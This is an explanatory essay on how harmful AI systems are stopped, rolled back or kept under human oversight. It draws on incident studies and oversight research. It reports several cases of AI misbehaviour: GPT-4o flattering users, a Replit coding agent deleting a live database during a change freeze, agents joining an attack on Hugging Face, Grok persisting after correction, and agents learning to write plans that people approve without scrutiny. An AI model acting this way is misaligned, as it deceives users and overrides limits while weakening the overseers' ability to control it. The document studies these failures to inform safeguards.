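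Who can roll back a change depends on who made it. The shop can restore its own earlier instructions and documents, which is enough if a mistaken edit to the returns policy caused the false answers. If the fault is in a rented model, only the provider can restore the earlier version, unless the contract lets the shop choose which version it uses.

Open conversations need separate treatment, because the restored model will read the faulty model's earlier replies and may continue in the same way. The shop can restart those conversations with a short explanation.

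Staff can take over from a chatbot only if there are enough of them to handle its conversations. Suppose the chatbot's 20,000 replies an hour belong to 4,000 conversations, and an employee can finish ten conversations an hour. Replacing the chatbot completely would take 400 employees. Replacing it on one topic that comes up in 2% of conversations would take eight. A shop with eight people on duty can therefore hand that topic to staff, but to stop the chatbot completely it needs a fallback that requires no staff.

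Withdrawal means removing the chatbot and leaving customers with, for example, the written returns policy and a phone number. It is the right choice if nobody knows how far the fault extends. The shop should then search its logs for everyone who received the false answer, because the customer who complains, as Jake Moffatt did to Air Canada, may not be the only one it misled.

### Pulling the plug on an agent

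The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents of unsanctioned activity, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its central demand, that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent at once.

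The NCSC adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough. It recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's access to the network and interrupt its communication with the model. Without the model, the agent can't decide on a new step, but a script it has already started can keep running. Cutting off network access prevents that script from reaching outside systems.

Much of the NCSC's other advice makes such a halt easier. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can shut it out without locking out a person or another program. Its passwords and keys should expire as soon as practical, and named people should be responsible for it. Organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to intervene, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose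 agent is contacting them, which Hugging Face could not do.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, draws a similar lesson from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He writes that companies shouldn't test without monitoring, or monitor "without control".

Pulling the plug still doesn't bring back what the agent has sent. Imagine an agent that pays the shop's suppliers. At 9:45 it starts paying old invoices a second time, at $500 a minute, and at 10:00 an engineer revokes its credentials. It has by then sent 15 wrong payments, worth $7,500. The engineer has prevented the sixteenth, but the other 15 are out of the agent's hands:

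1. The model produces a request to pay an invoice.
2. A program holding the shop's credentials passes the request to a payment service.
3. The service accepts the instruction and tells the bank to move the money.
4. The bank credits the supplier.

After the third step, the transfer goes ahead whether or not the model and the program are running. The shop has to ask the payment service to cancel any transfer that is still pending, and ask the suppliers to return any money they have already received. Perez makes the same point about an agent that sells someone's investments, because reversing a completed trade is slow, costly and often incomplete.

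The engineer could even make things worse. If the credentials she revoked were the only ones that could cancel a payment, the shop can no longer cancel payments, so it should keep a separate account for cancellations. Restarting the agent is also risky, because it may pay an invoice twice if it was halted after a payment went out but before it recorded the payment. Before the restart, somebody has to compare the agent's records with the bank's and look for payments it scheduled for later.

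### Automatic cut-offs

Some faults do serious damage within two seconds, which is too fast for a person to stop the system. The NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. An automatic cut-off follows a set rule, so it doesn't have to wait for a person to decide. Chemical plants have long used these. Sensors measure pressure or temperature, and if a reading crosses a limit, valves bring the plant to a safe state. In a common design, the valves also do this if power or signal is lost.

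A cut-off takes the shop chatbot offline when the number of flagged replies in an hour reaches a limit, but that limit is hard to choose. Suppose a classifier checks the chatbot's 20,000 replies an hour and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an average of 20 an hour, when the chatbot is working normally. Suppose also that a fault at the start of an hour makes 1% of replies harmful, and that the classifier catches all of them.

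| Limit | False shutdowns of a healthy chatbot | Time to stop the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 flags an hour | about 190 a year | about 8 minutes |
| 40 flags an hour | about one every two years | about 11 minutes |

With the higher limit, the shop waits nearly three minutes longer and sends about nine more harmful replies. But it avoids almost all the false shutdowns, which would probably have led staff to disable the cut-off.

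This assumes that false flags occur independently, but a celebrity's suicide might lead many customers to mention self-harm on the same day. The cut-off would then withdraw the chatbot just when more people than usual need a crisis number. It would also fail to trigger if the chatbot gave many customers invented returns policies, because the classifier doesn't detect them.

An automatic safeguard can itself be dangerous. The 737 MAX had software meant to stop the nose from rising too far, but a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally. Attackers can also target a safeguard. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers that handle emergency shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

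The NCSC has addressed a similar problem in cyber defence, where an automatic response to an attack can break the systems it protects. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's advice to estimate the risk of each action and automate the least risky first, which is often just advising a person. For the shop, a rule could hide a product or switch to the bestseller list without asking anyone, because both are easy to reverse. Withdrawing a chatbot that people may be using in a crisis is a harder case. The rule could show a helpline number and call an engineer, and withdraw the chatbot automatically only at a much higher limit.

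### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the second it admitted that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

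| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The fault therefore lasted about five days from the start of the release. OpenAI took roughly three days to recognise it and about two to remove it. It had missed a chance to catch the fault before the release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good, however, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead. An A/B test of whether people like a model detects flattery poorly, since people tend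 to like being flattered.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't need to know this to act. It changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, then rolled back the whole update, including its improvements. ChatGPT stayed available throughout because OpenAI had an earlier version ready, though OpenAI took a day to make the switch to avoid introducing new faults.

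OpenAI promised to test later releases for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even if the A/B results are good. These are sensible conditions for a restart, but OpenAI was the only judge of whether it had met them. A rollback also brings back any faults in the earlier version. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so his parents' allegations concern earlier versions of GPT-4o.

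### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's stop in June 2026 began with an order from outside the company. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. In Fable, classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

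On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government cited a demonstrated method of getting round Fable's safeguards but gave no specific national-security finding. In its statement that day, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the danger.

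The halt was quick but very imprecise. Anthropic's controls could sort requests by subject and customers by programme, but the order required sorting users by nationality, which the controls couldn't do. American users lost Fable although the order didn't concern them, and the cyber-defenders lost a tool intended for protecting other people's systems. A company can stop part of a system's use only if it has already built in a way to separate that part from the rest. The American regulator's recall of two million Teslas in 2023 was precise because an over-the-air update restricted the Autosteer function while every car stayed on the road. Checking every user's nationality would have made Anthropic's stop narrower too, but it would have intruded considerably on users' privacy.

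Anthropic restored access in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos towards the end of June, and *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, described the return of Fable. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the method the government had pointed to. This gave both sides something definite to test, which most restarts lack. Other ways round the safeguards could still have existed, so the restart also depended on someone watching for them.

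## Why harmful systems keep running

OpenAI removed its flattering update within five days, but nobody stopped most of the harmful AI systems in the public record. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found no sign that anyone stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. He took a copy of the database from May 2026, set aside 80 incidents to develop his classification rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm.

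### What counts as a stop

Perez counts a stop only if something interrupted the system's operation. An apology, an internal review, a later patch or a lawsuit doesn't qualify, and neither does withdrawing a system once the harm is over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol when the path was clear. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez records no stop. He does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. That harm was also over by the time Uber acted, so it isn't obvious why he treats the two cases differently.

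Institutions made most of the 241 stops that Perez found. Companies and other private organisations halted systems in 76 incidents, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off systems in another 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

The database mostly collects harms that happened, so a company that quietly stops a fault before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% figure is therefore not the chance that an off switch will fail. The classification is also uncertain. The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models' answers matched, and changed five.

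The main result still seems fairly robust. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop. Perez counted doubtful cases as having a stop, and counting them as having none raises the overall figure to about 86%.

### Stops and autonomy

Perez also sorted the systems by how much they did on their own. A non-agentic system either returns an output for a person to act on or reacts to a momentary condition, as automatic emergency braking does. An assistive system helps a person decide. An agentic system, such as a self-driving car, pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision.

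| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 155 (17.6%) | 48 (22.9%) | 38 (31.7%) |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| A stop was possible, but legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

The numbers of unused stops come from subtracting Perez's other figures from his totals. He gives no separate stop rate for recommenders or chatbots, but most would presumably count as non-agentic, the group with the lowest rate.

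Agentic systems were stopped at the highest rate. Their odds of being stopped were about twice those of non-agentic systems, and about three times as high when Perez compared systems that had caused the same kind of harm. The kind of harm therefore doesn't explain the difference, even though two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical safety. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that these machines may really be more dangerous, but he says his evidence can't settle which.

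Part of the explanation may be that many agentic systems in the database are vehicles. Crashes have witnesses, one company usually runs the cars, and a regulator can suspend its permit, as California did to the self-driving company Pony.ai in 2021. When a recommender shows slimming products to the wrong people, nobody else sees it, and the recommender doesn't need a permit to run. This is a guess, and the classification by autonomy is among the least reliable parts of the study because the two models often classified the same system differently.

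Wang and colleagues also classified their 695 incidents by autonomy, as low if the user took part in each of the system's contributions and high if the system led the work. All 12 failure types they identified occurred at both levels, but in different forms. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and he learned of it only afterwards. He could have refused if the agent had only suggested the deletion.

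This helps explain why agentic systems can have the highest stop rate and still so often lack a technical stop. Somebody can suspend an agent after it has done damage, but the damaging action may finish before anyone can react. Allmendinger and colleagues can't confirm or challenge this pattern because they classified incidents by the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which organisation was responsible, but not by autonomy.

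### What was missing

Perez judged that all 972 incidents without a stop could, in principle, have been stopped. In 340 of them (35%), somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In 506 (52%), the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make somebody else use them. In the other 126 (13%), somebody would first have had to invent or build the technology.

Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of harm. Legal authority was missing in 92% of these cases when the harm was economic, 90% when it was societal and 83% when it was informational, such as defamation, but in only 20% when it was physical. Chatbots accounted for 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases where the gap was technical, more than one might expect of systems without a body. Most of these 18 cases involved self-harm or bad medical advice, and the chatbots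 probably lacked a reliable way to recognise the danger during the conversation.

The conclusion that the gap is mostly legal depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. He classified fake videos and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the law neither required its removal nor provided a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

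Perez acknowledges that a reader could classify many of these cases as technical, since nobody can reliably screen such content before people post it. His choice is defensible for a study of stopping harm, because a platform can remove a fake video once someone reports it, even if no filter could have caught it. But the overall percentage is less informative than the contrast between kinds of harm. That contrast is large, although his classification rule affects it too, because most of the fake content falls under the three kinds of harm with high legal shares.

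It is also hard to distinguish an unused stop from a missing one. If a company could switch off its own system but no law obliges it to, one reader might call the stop available because the company could act, while another might call it absent because nobody could make the company act. The two models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available.

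Perez's categories describe what was missing but don't explain why the people involved behaved as they did. A harmful system can keep running for at least six common reasons, and several can apply at once.

### Nobody notices the harm

In November 2018 a researcher published a comparison of how two services that claimed to read emotions from faces, Microsoft's and Face++, rated photographs of professional basketball players. Both services rated Black players as showing more negative emotions than white players, and Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled equally. A customer who submitted one photograph would have received a plausible score, with no sign that anything was wrong.

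Microsoft knew of the general risk. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, three months before the comparison appeared, the company had warned investors in its annual report that data for AI might "contain biased information". It added nothing on the subject in its next quarterly report. In June 2022, more than three years after the comparison appeared, Microsoft announced that it would retire the emotion feature.

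Companies seldom disclose such harms themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found only 33 of the incidents there, or 1.7%. Companies have to report only what matters to investors, so they may have known about the rest. Either way, the public usually depends on journalists, researchers or victims to find out.

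Harm that builds slowly is especially easy to miss. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a halt. People can detect such drift if they look for it. In one experiment he cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The shop would need something similar for its recommender, such as a weekly count of the slimming products recommended to each customer group.

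### Nobody has the authority

Courts in several American states have used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, to help decide bail or sentences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica published evidence that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. That same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it at sentencing, subject to certain cautions. Perez treats COMPAS as his main example of missing authority, because no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it.

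The claim that nobody had the power to stop the program is only partly convincing. The Wisconsin court considered a challenge and declined to stop it, which looks more like a decision than a lack of power. Each state could also have stopped using the program. But nobody had the authority to decide for every court at once, so critics had to win the same argument again in each state.

A harmful system may also keep running because nobody present has the authority to stop it. Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. She can see the danger but isn't allowed to give the agent orders, and the oven has no button that works without an account. Perez asks four questions about any stop, including who may use it and whose knowledge counts, to expose gaps like this. The shop employee who reads complaints about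 the slimming product may be in the same position if only the engineers can hide a product.

### The owner prefers to continue

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, showed that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

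The harm was publicly known, and the city had full authority over the website. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot running as a pilot that the city would improve. The city strengthened its warnings that answers might be incorrect, but this did little for users, because business owners who needed to ask a question couldn't tell whether the answer was wrong.

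Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would shut the chatbot down, about 22 months after the first reports of its bad advice. He called it unusable and presented the closure as a way to save money. Saving money seems to have influenced the decision more than the harm to the people the chatbot misinformed.

A private company may have an even stronger reason to wait. The shop's faulty recommender did $10,000 of damage an hour. Suppose switching to the bestseller list would cost the shop $2,000 an hour in lost sales. If the shop bears only 5% of the damage, through refunds and complaints, the fault costs it $500 an hour, so it saves $1,500 an hour by leaving the recommender running. Switching saves the shop money only if it bears more than 20% of the damage.

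The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied fit this reasoning. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved, either before or soon after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which often expose them to claims. They did so for 2% of incidents that harmed society as a whole, such as disinformation. The researchers infer that companies mostly disclose harm to others once it threatens to cost them money. However, the researchers couldn't observe those costs directly, so some companies may have left out expensive risks.

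Some companies have changed or shut down AI systems after pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy. The self-driving company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. Disclosing a risk to investors did not by itself bring about these changes.

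### Other services depend on the system

Dependence can keep a system running after its faults are well known. One example outside AI is Horizon, the accounting software in Britain's post offices. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of branch managers of theft or false accounting. In December 2019 the High Court in London ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

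The Post Office was still using Horizon years later because it couldn't switch the system off without closing the counters at more than 11,000 branches, and the project to replace it had fallen behind. The judge found that the version in use by 2019 was much more reliable than the earlier ones, so continuing to use it was less reckless than it sounds.

An AI system can become just as hard to stop if an organisation dismisses the people who used to do the work or connects other software to the system. The longer it runs, the more it costs to halt and the easier it is to justify another month. Perez proposes a law requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to keep up a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Organisations seldom do this voluntarily, probably because it would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

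### Users resist its removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people in every 100 million. Thousands signed petitions to keep it, but OpenAI went ahead. The company gave users' shift to newer models as its main reason and did not present the removal as a response to harm.

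OpenAI restored GPT-4o before the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued over it, and kept it available for more than five months after they sued. No court has decided whether the model was defective, so this timeline doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly kept a dangerous product available. But the restoration shows that a group of loyal users can get a company to reverse a removal within a day, at least when the company has other reasons to do so.

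Users' objections to losing a chatbot deserve some weight. A person who talks to one every evening may suffer when it disappears, and two weeks' notice is better than none. But if a model harms people by flattering them or encouraging them to depend on it, some of those people will be among its strongest defenders.

### Copies run elsewhere

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it let developers keep using the model in their own apps. OpenAI can still end that access because the model runs on computers the company controls or rents. A system's maker can't do this when other people have their own copies.

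In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days, after a journalist wrote about it, and admitted that copies would probably circulate. In July the code-sharing platform GitHub was removing versions that other people had uploaded.

The same applies to any company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. The company can stop offering the download, and a platform can delete the copies it hosts, but neither can delete copies on private computers. Each copy's owner could still switch it off, but nobody can any longer halt them all. This is probably the closest that ordinary software comes to a system that, strictly speaking, no human can stop.

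### Unable or unwilling

Perez found only two incidents that he classed as resistance, where an AI system acted against its limits, and neither is a clear example. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, but Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to stop. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

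Perez's data end before July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped that attack itself, so when an agent evades one organisation's limits, another organisation may still be able to stop it.

People often say that nobody can stop a system when they mean that nobody has. Perez's figures allow a rough estimate of how often somebody could have. Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, somebody had a usable way to do so in at least 340, or 35%. If the owner could also have acted in all 506 cases of missing legal authority, the share rises to 87%. The true share is probably between the two, because in some of those 506 cases a fake video had already spread beyond its maker's control.

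The remaining 13% mostly concern a single moment rather than a system's whole life. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from a bright sky, and the Tesla's driver died. Perez classifies this as a missing technology because no existing system could have detected the lorry in time. Tesla could still have restricted Autopilot in its other cars the next day.

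The right remedy depends on whether anyone had time to stop the system. Better sensors or a delay before irreversible actions might prevent a crash or a deleted database, but they would not have helped with New York's chatbot, which the city could have switched off at any time. The shop couldn't have stopped the recommender from showing the customer the first slimming product, because the page loaded in less than a second. But if she complains and the shop leaves the recommender unchanged, the shop has chosen to allow the next such recommendation.

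## Whether a human reviewer would help

Someone employed by the shop to check recommendations before customers saw them might have removed the slimming product. But the reviewer would have had to pick it out from thousands of harmless suggestions and guess that this customer was at risk. Researchers have tested how well doctors, judges and programmers do this kind of work, with mixed results.

### The case for leaving people out

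The most obvious objections to review are volume, speed and cost. The shop would need about 33,000 people on duty to check every recommendation, and customers would have to wait for their pages to load. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large international group of experts, notes that keeping a person in the loop is often impractical in chat services with millions of users. Reviewers of a chatbot would also have to read private conversations. And people are less consistent than a ranking model, which gives the same data the same score every time.

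A more troubling objection is that reviewers can make a system's decisions worse, because they sometimes block or change good outputs:

benefit of review = harmful outputs caught × harm of each − good outputs spoiled × cost of each

Suppose the shop's chatbot sends 20,000 replies an hour, of which 20 are harmful, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. If the reviewers spoil more than 10 of the 19,980 good replies, or about one in 2,000, they make more mistakes than they correct. But if a harmful reply does 100 times as much damage as a spoiled one, they can spoil up to 1,000 good replies an hour before review does more harm than good.

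Human review is hardest to justify when a system is accurate and its mistakes are minor. This is the best argument for fully automating low-stakes decisions, such as which novel to show first. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that may discuss medicines or suicide.

### Experiments that combine people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

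| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

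People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average.

The results behind these averages vary very widely between experiments, most of which predate today's chatbots. The experiments also mostly measure overall performance, such as accuracy across many cases, so preventing one disaster may count no more than correcting a trivial error.

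### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Outside the laboratory, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule the recommendation. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

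A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges indicated what those detained by stricter judges would have done.

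At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance when they overruled it. The less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

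The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar experience to their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to facts the algorithm lacked, such as mental health and ability to pay. Some reviewers can therefore improve on an algorithm, but an organisation has to measure its reviewers' decisions to find out which ones do.

### Automation bias with language models

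Recent experiments with language models show when people accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

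Citations helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues argue that this is not indiscriminate automation bias, since physicians resisted much of the bad advice.

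Calculated from the published counts, the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. As reviewers of the model, the physicians in effect caught 31 of its 92 errors and rejected 67 of its 644 right answers. The questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, so it might do less well with real patients. But Everett and colleagues found something similar in a randomised trial in 2026. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

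Coding agents present a similar difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a plausible defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, even when they were very confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed them.

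A better interface may not make human reviewers more accurate. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Automation bias is not always strong, however. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which did not use a language model, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Right advice led them to correct an error in 29. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

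The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement, but people working with it matched or beat it on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. Checking separate requirements, rather than accepting or rejecting one overall answer, may have helped them.

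### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that supervising a machine can be harder than doing the job, because automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the rare and difficult situations. People who no longer do the routine work lose practice and have a weaker grasp of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

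Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". After five years of automatic lists, an employee at the shop who used to choose the products for the home page may no longer know what a good page looks like.

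*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen with AI agents. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and nearly every request is harmless, so the user starts approving without reading. As the agent does more of the work, the user understands less of it and becomes worse at judging the requests that matter. If the developer then counts approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to write confident, simple plans that people approve quickly.

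Some evidence supports the early steps. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. The last step is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the pages a search engine gives them, but an agent has them authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust the system more because of them. The second reply has more evidence behind it, including the result from Vaccaro and colleagues. Nobody yet knows how well people will adapt over many years.

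### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe.

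Green's main example is the Wisconsin ruling that allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the program's errors. It also upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

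Oversight can also shift blame to the person with the least control over the system. After a false match by facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said the failure was "a horrible investigation". Yet the officers had not chosen the software, which by his own account was wrong 96% of the time.

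One reply to Green is that some overseers do well, including the better bail judges and, as Green acknowledges, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Another is that an algorithm with imperfect oversight may still be better than an official working alone.

Human reviewers can also shift blame onto the algorithm. The economist Albright studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This fits the idea that a judge risks less by releasing someone if she can point to the algorithm. A judge may be able to blame an algorithm in a way that a junior police officer can't.

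*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends human judgement because people can respond to features of a situation that nobody wrote into the rules. In its hypothetical example, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but someone watching the video sees that he has no weapon, and nothing more happens. The example supports human review, but its error is easy to see, unlike the silent defects that programmers missed.

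Green wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't propose letting the algorithm decide without people. The shop could likewise test whether its reviewers catch known errors before relying on them.

### Full automation and full autonomy

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy narrowly, so its objection may not cover all automation without review. It distinguishes systems that pursue objectives people have set, systems that also adapt to their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. Only the last kind, when it lacks responsible human oversight, is fully autonomous. The shop's recommender adapts to customers' clicks, but the shop chose its objective, so it is the second kind.

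Their main fear is that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one that endangers humanity. They also argue that systems can learn prejudice or deception from human data, and that this may not become apparent until the systems are in use. They do not accept that full autonomy would become safe at some future date.

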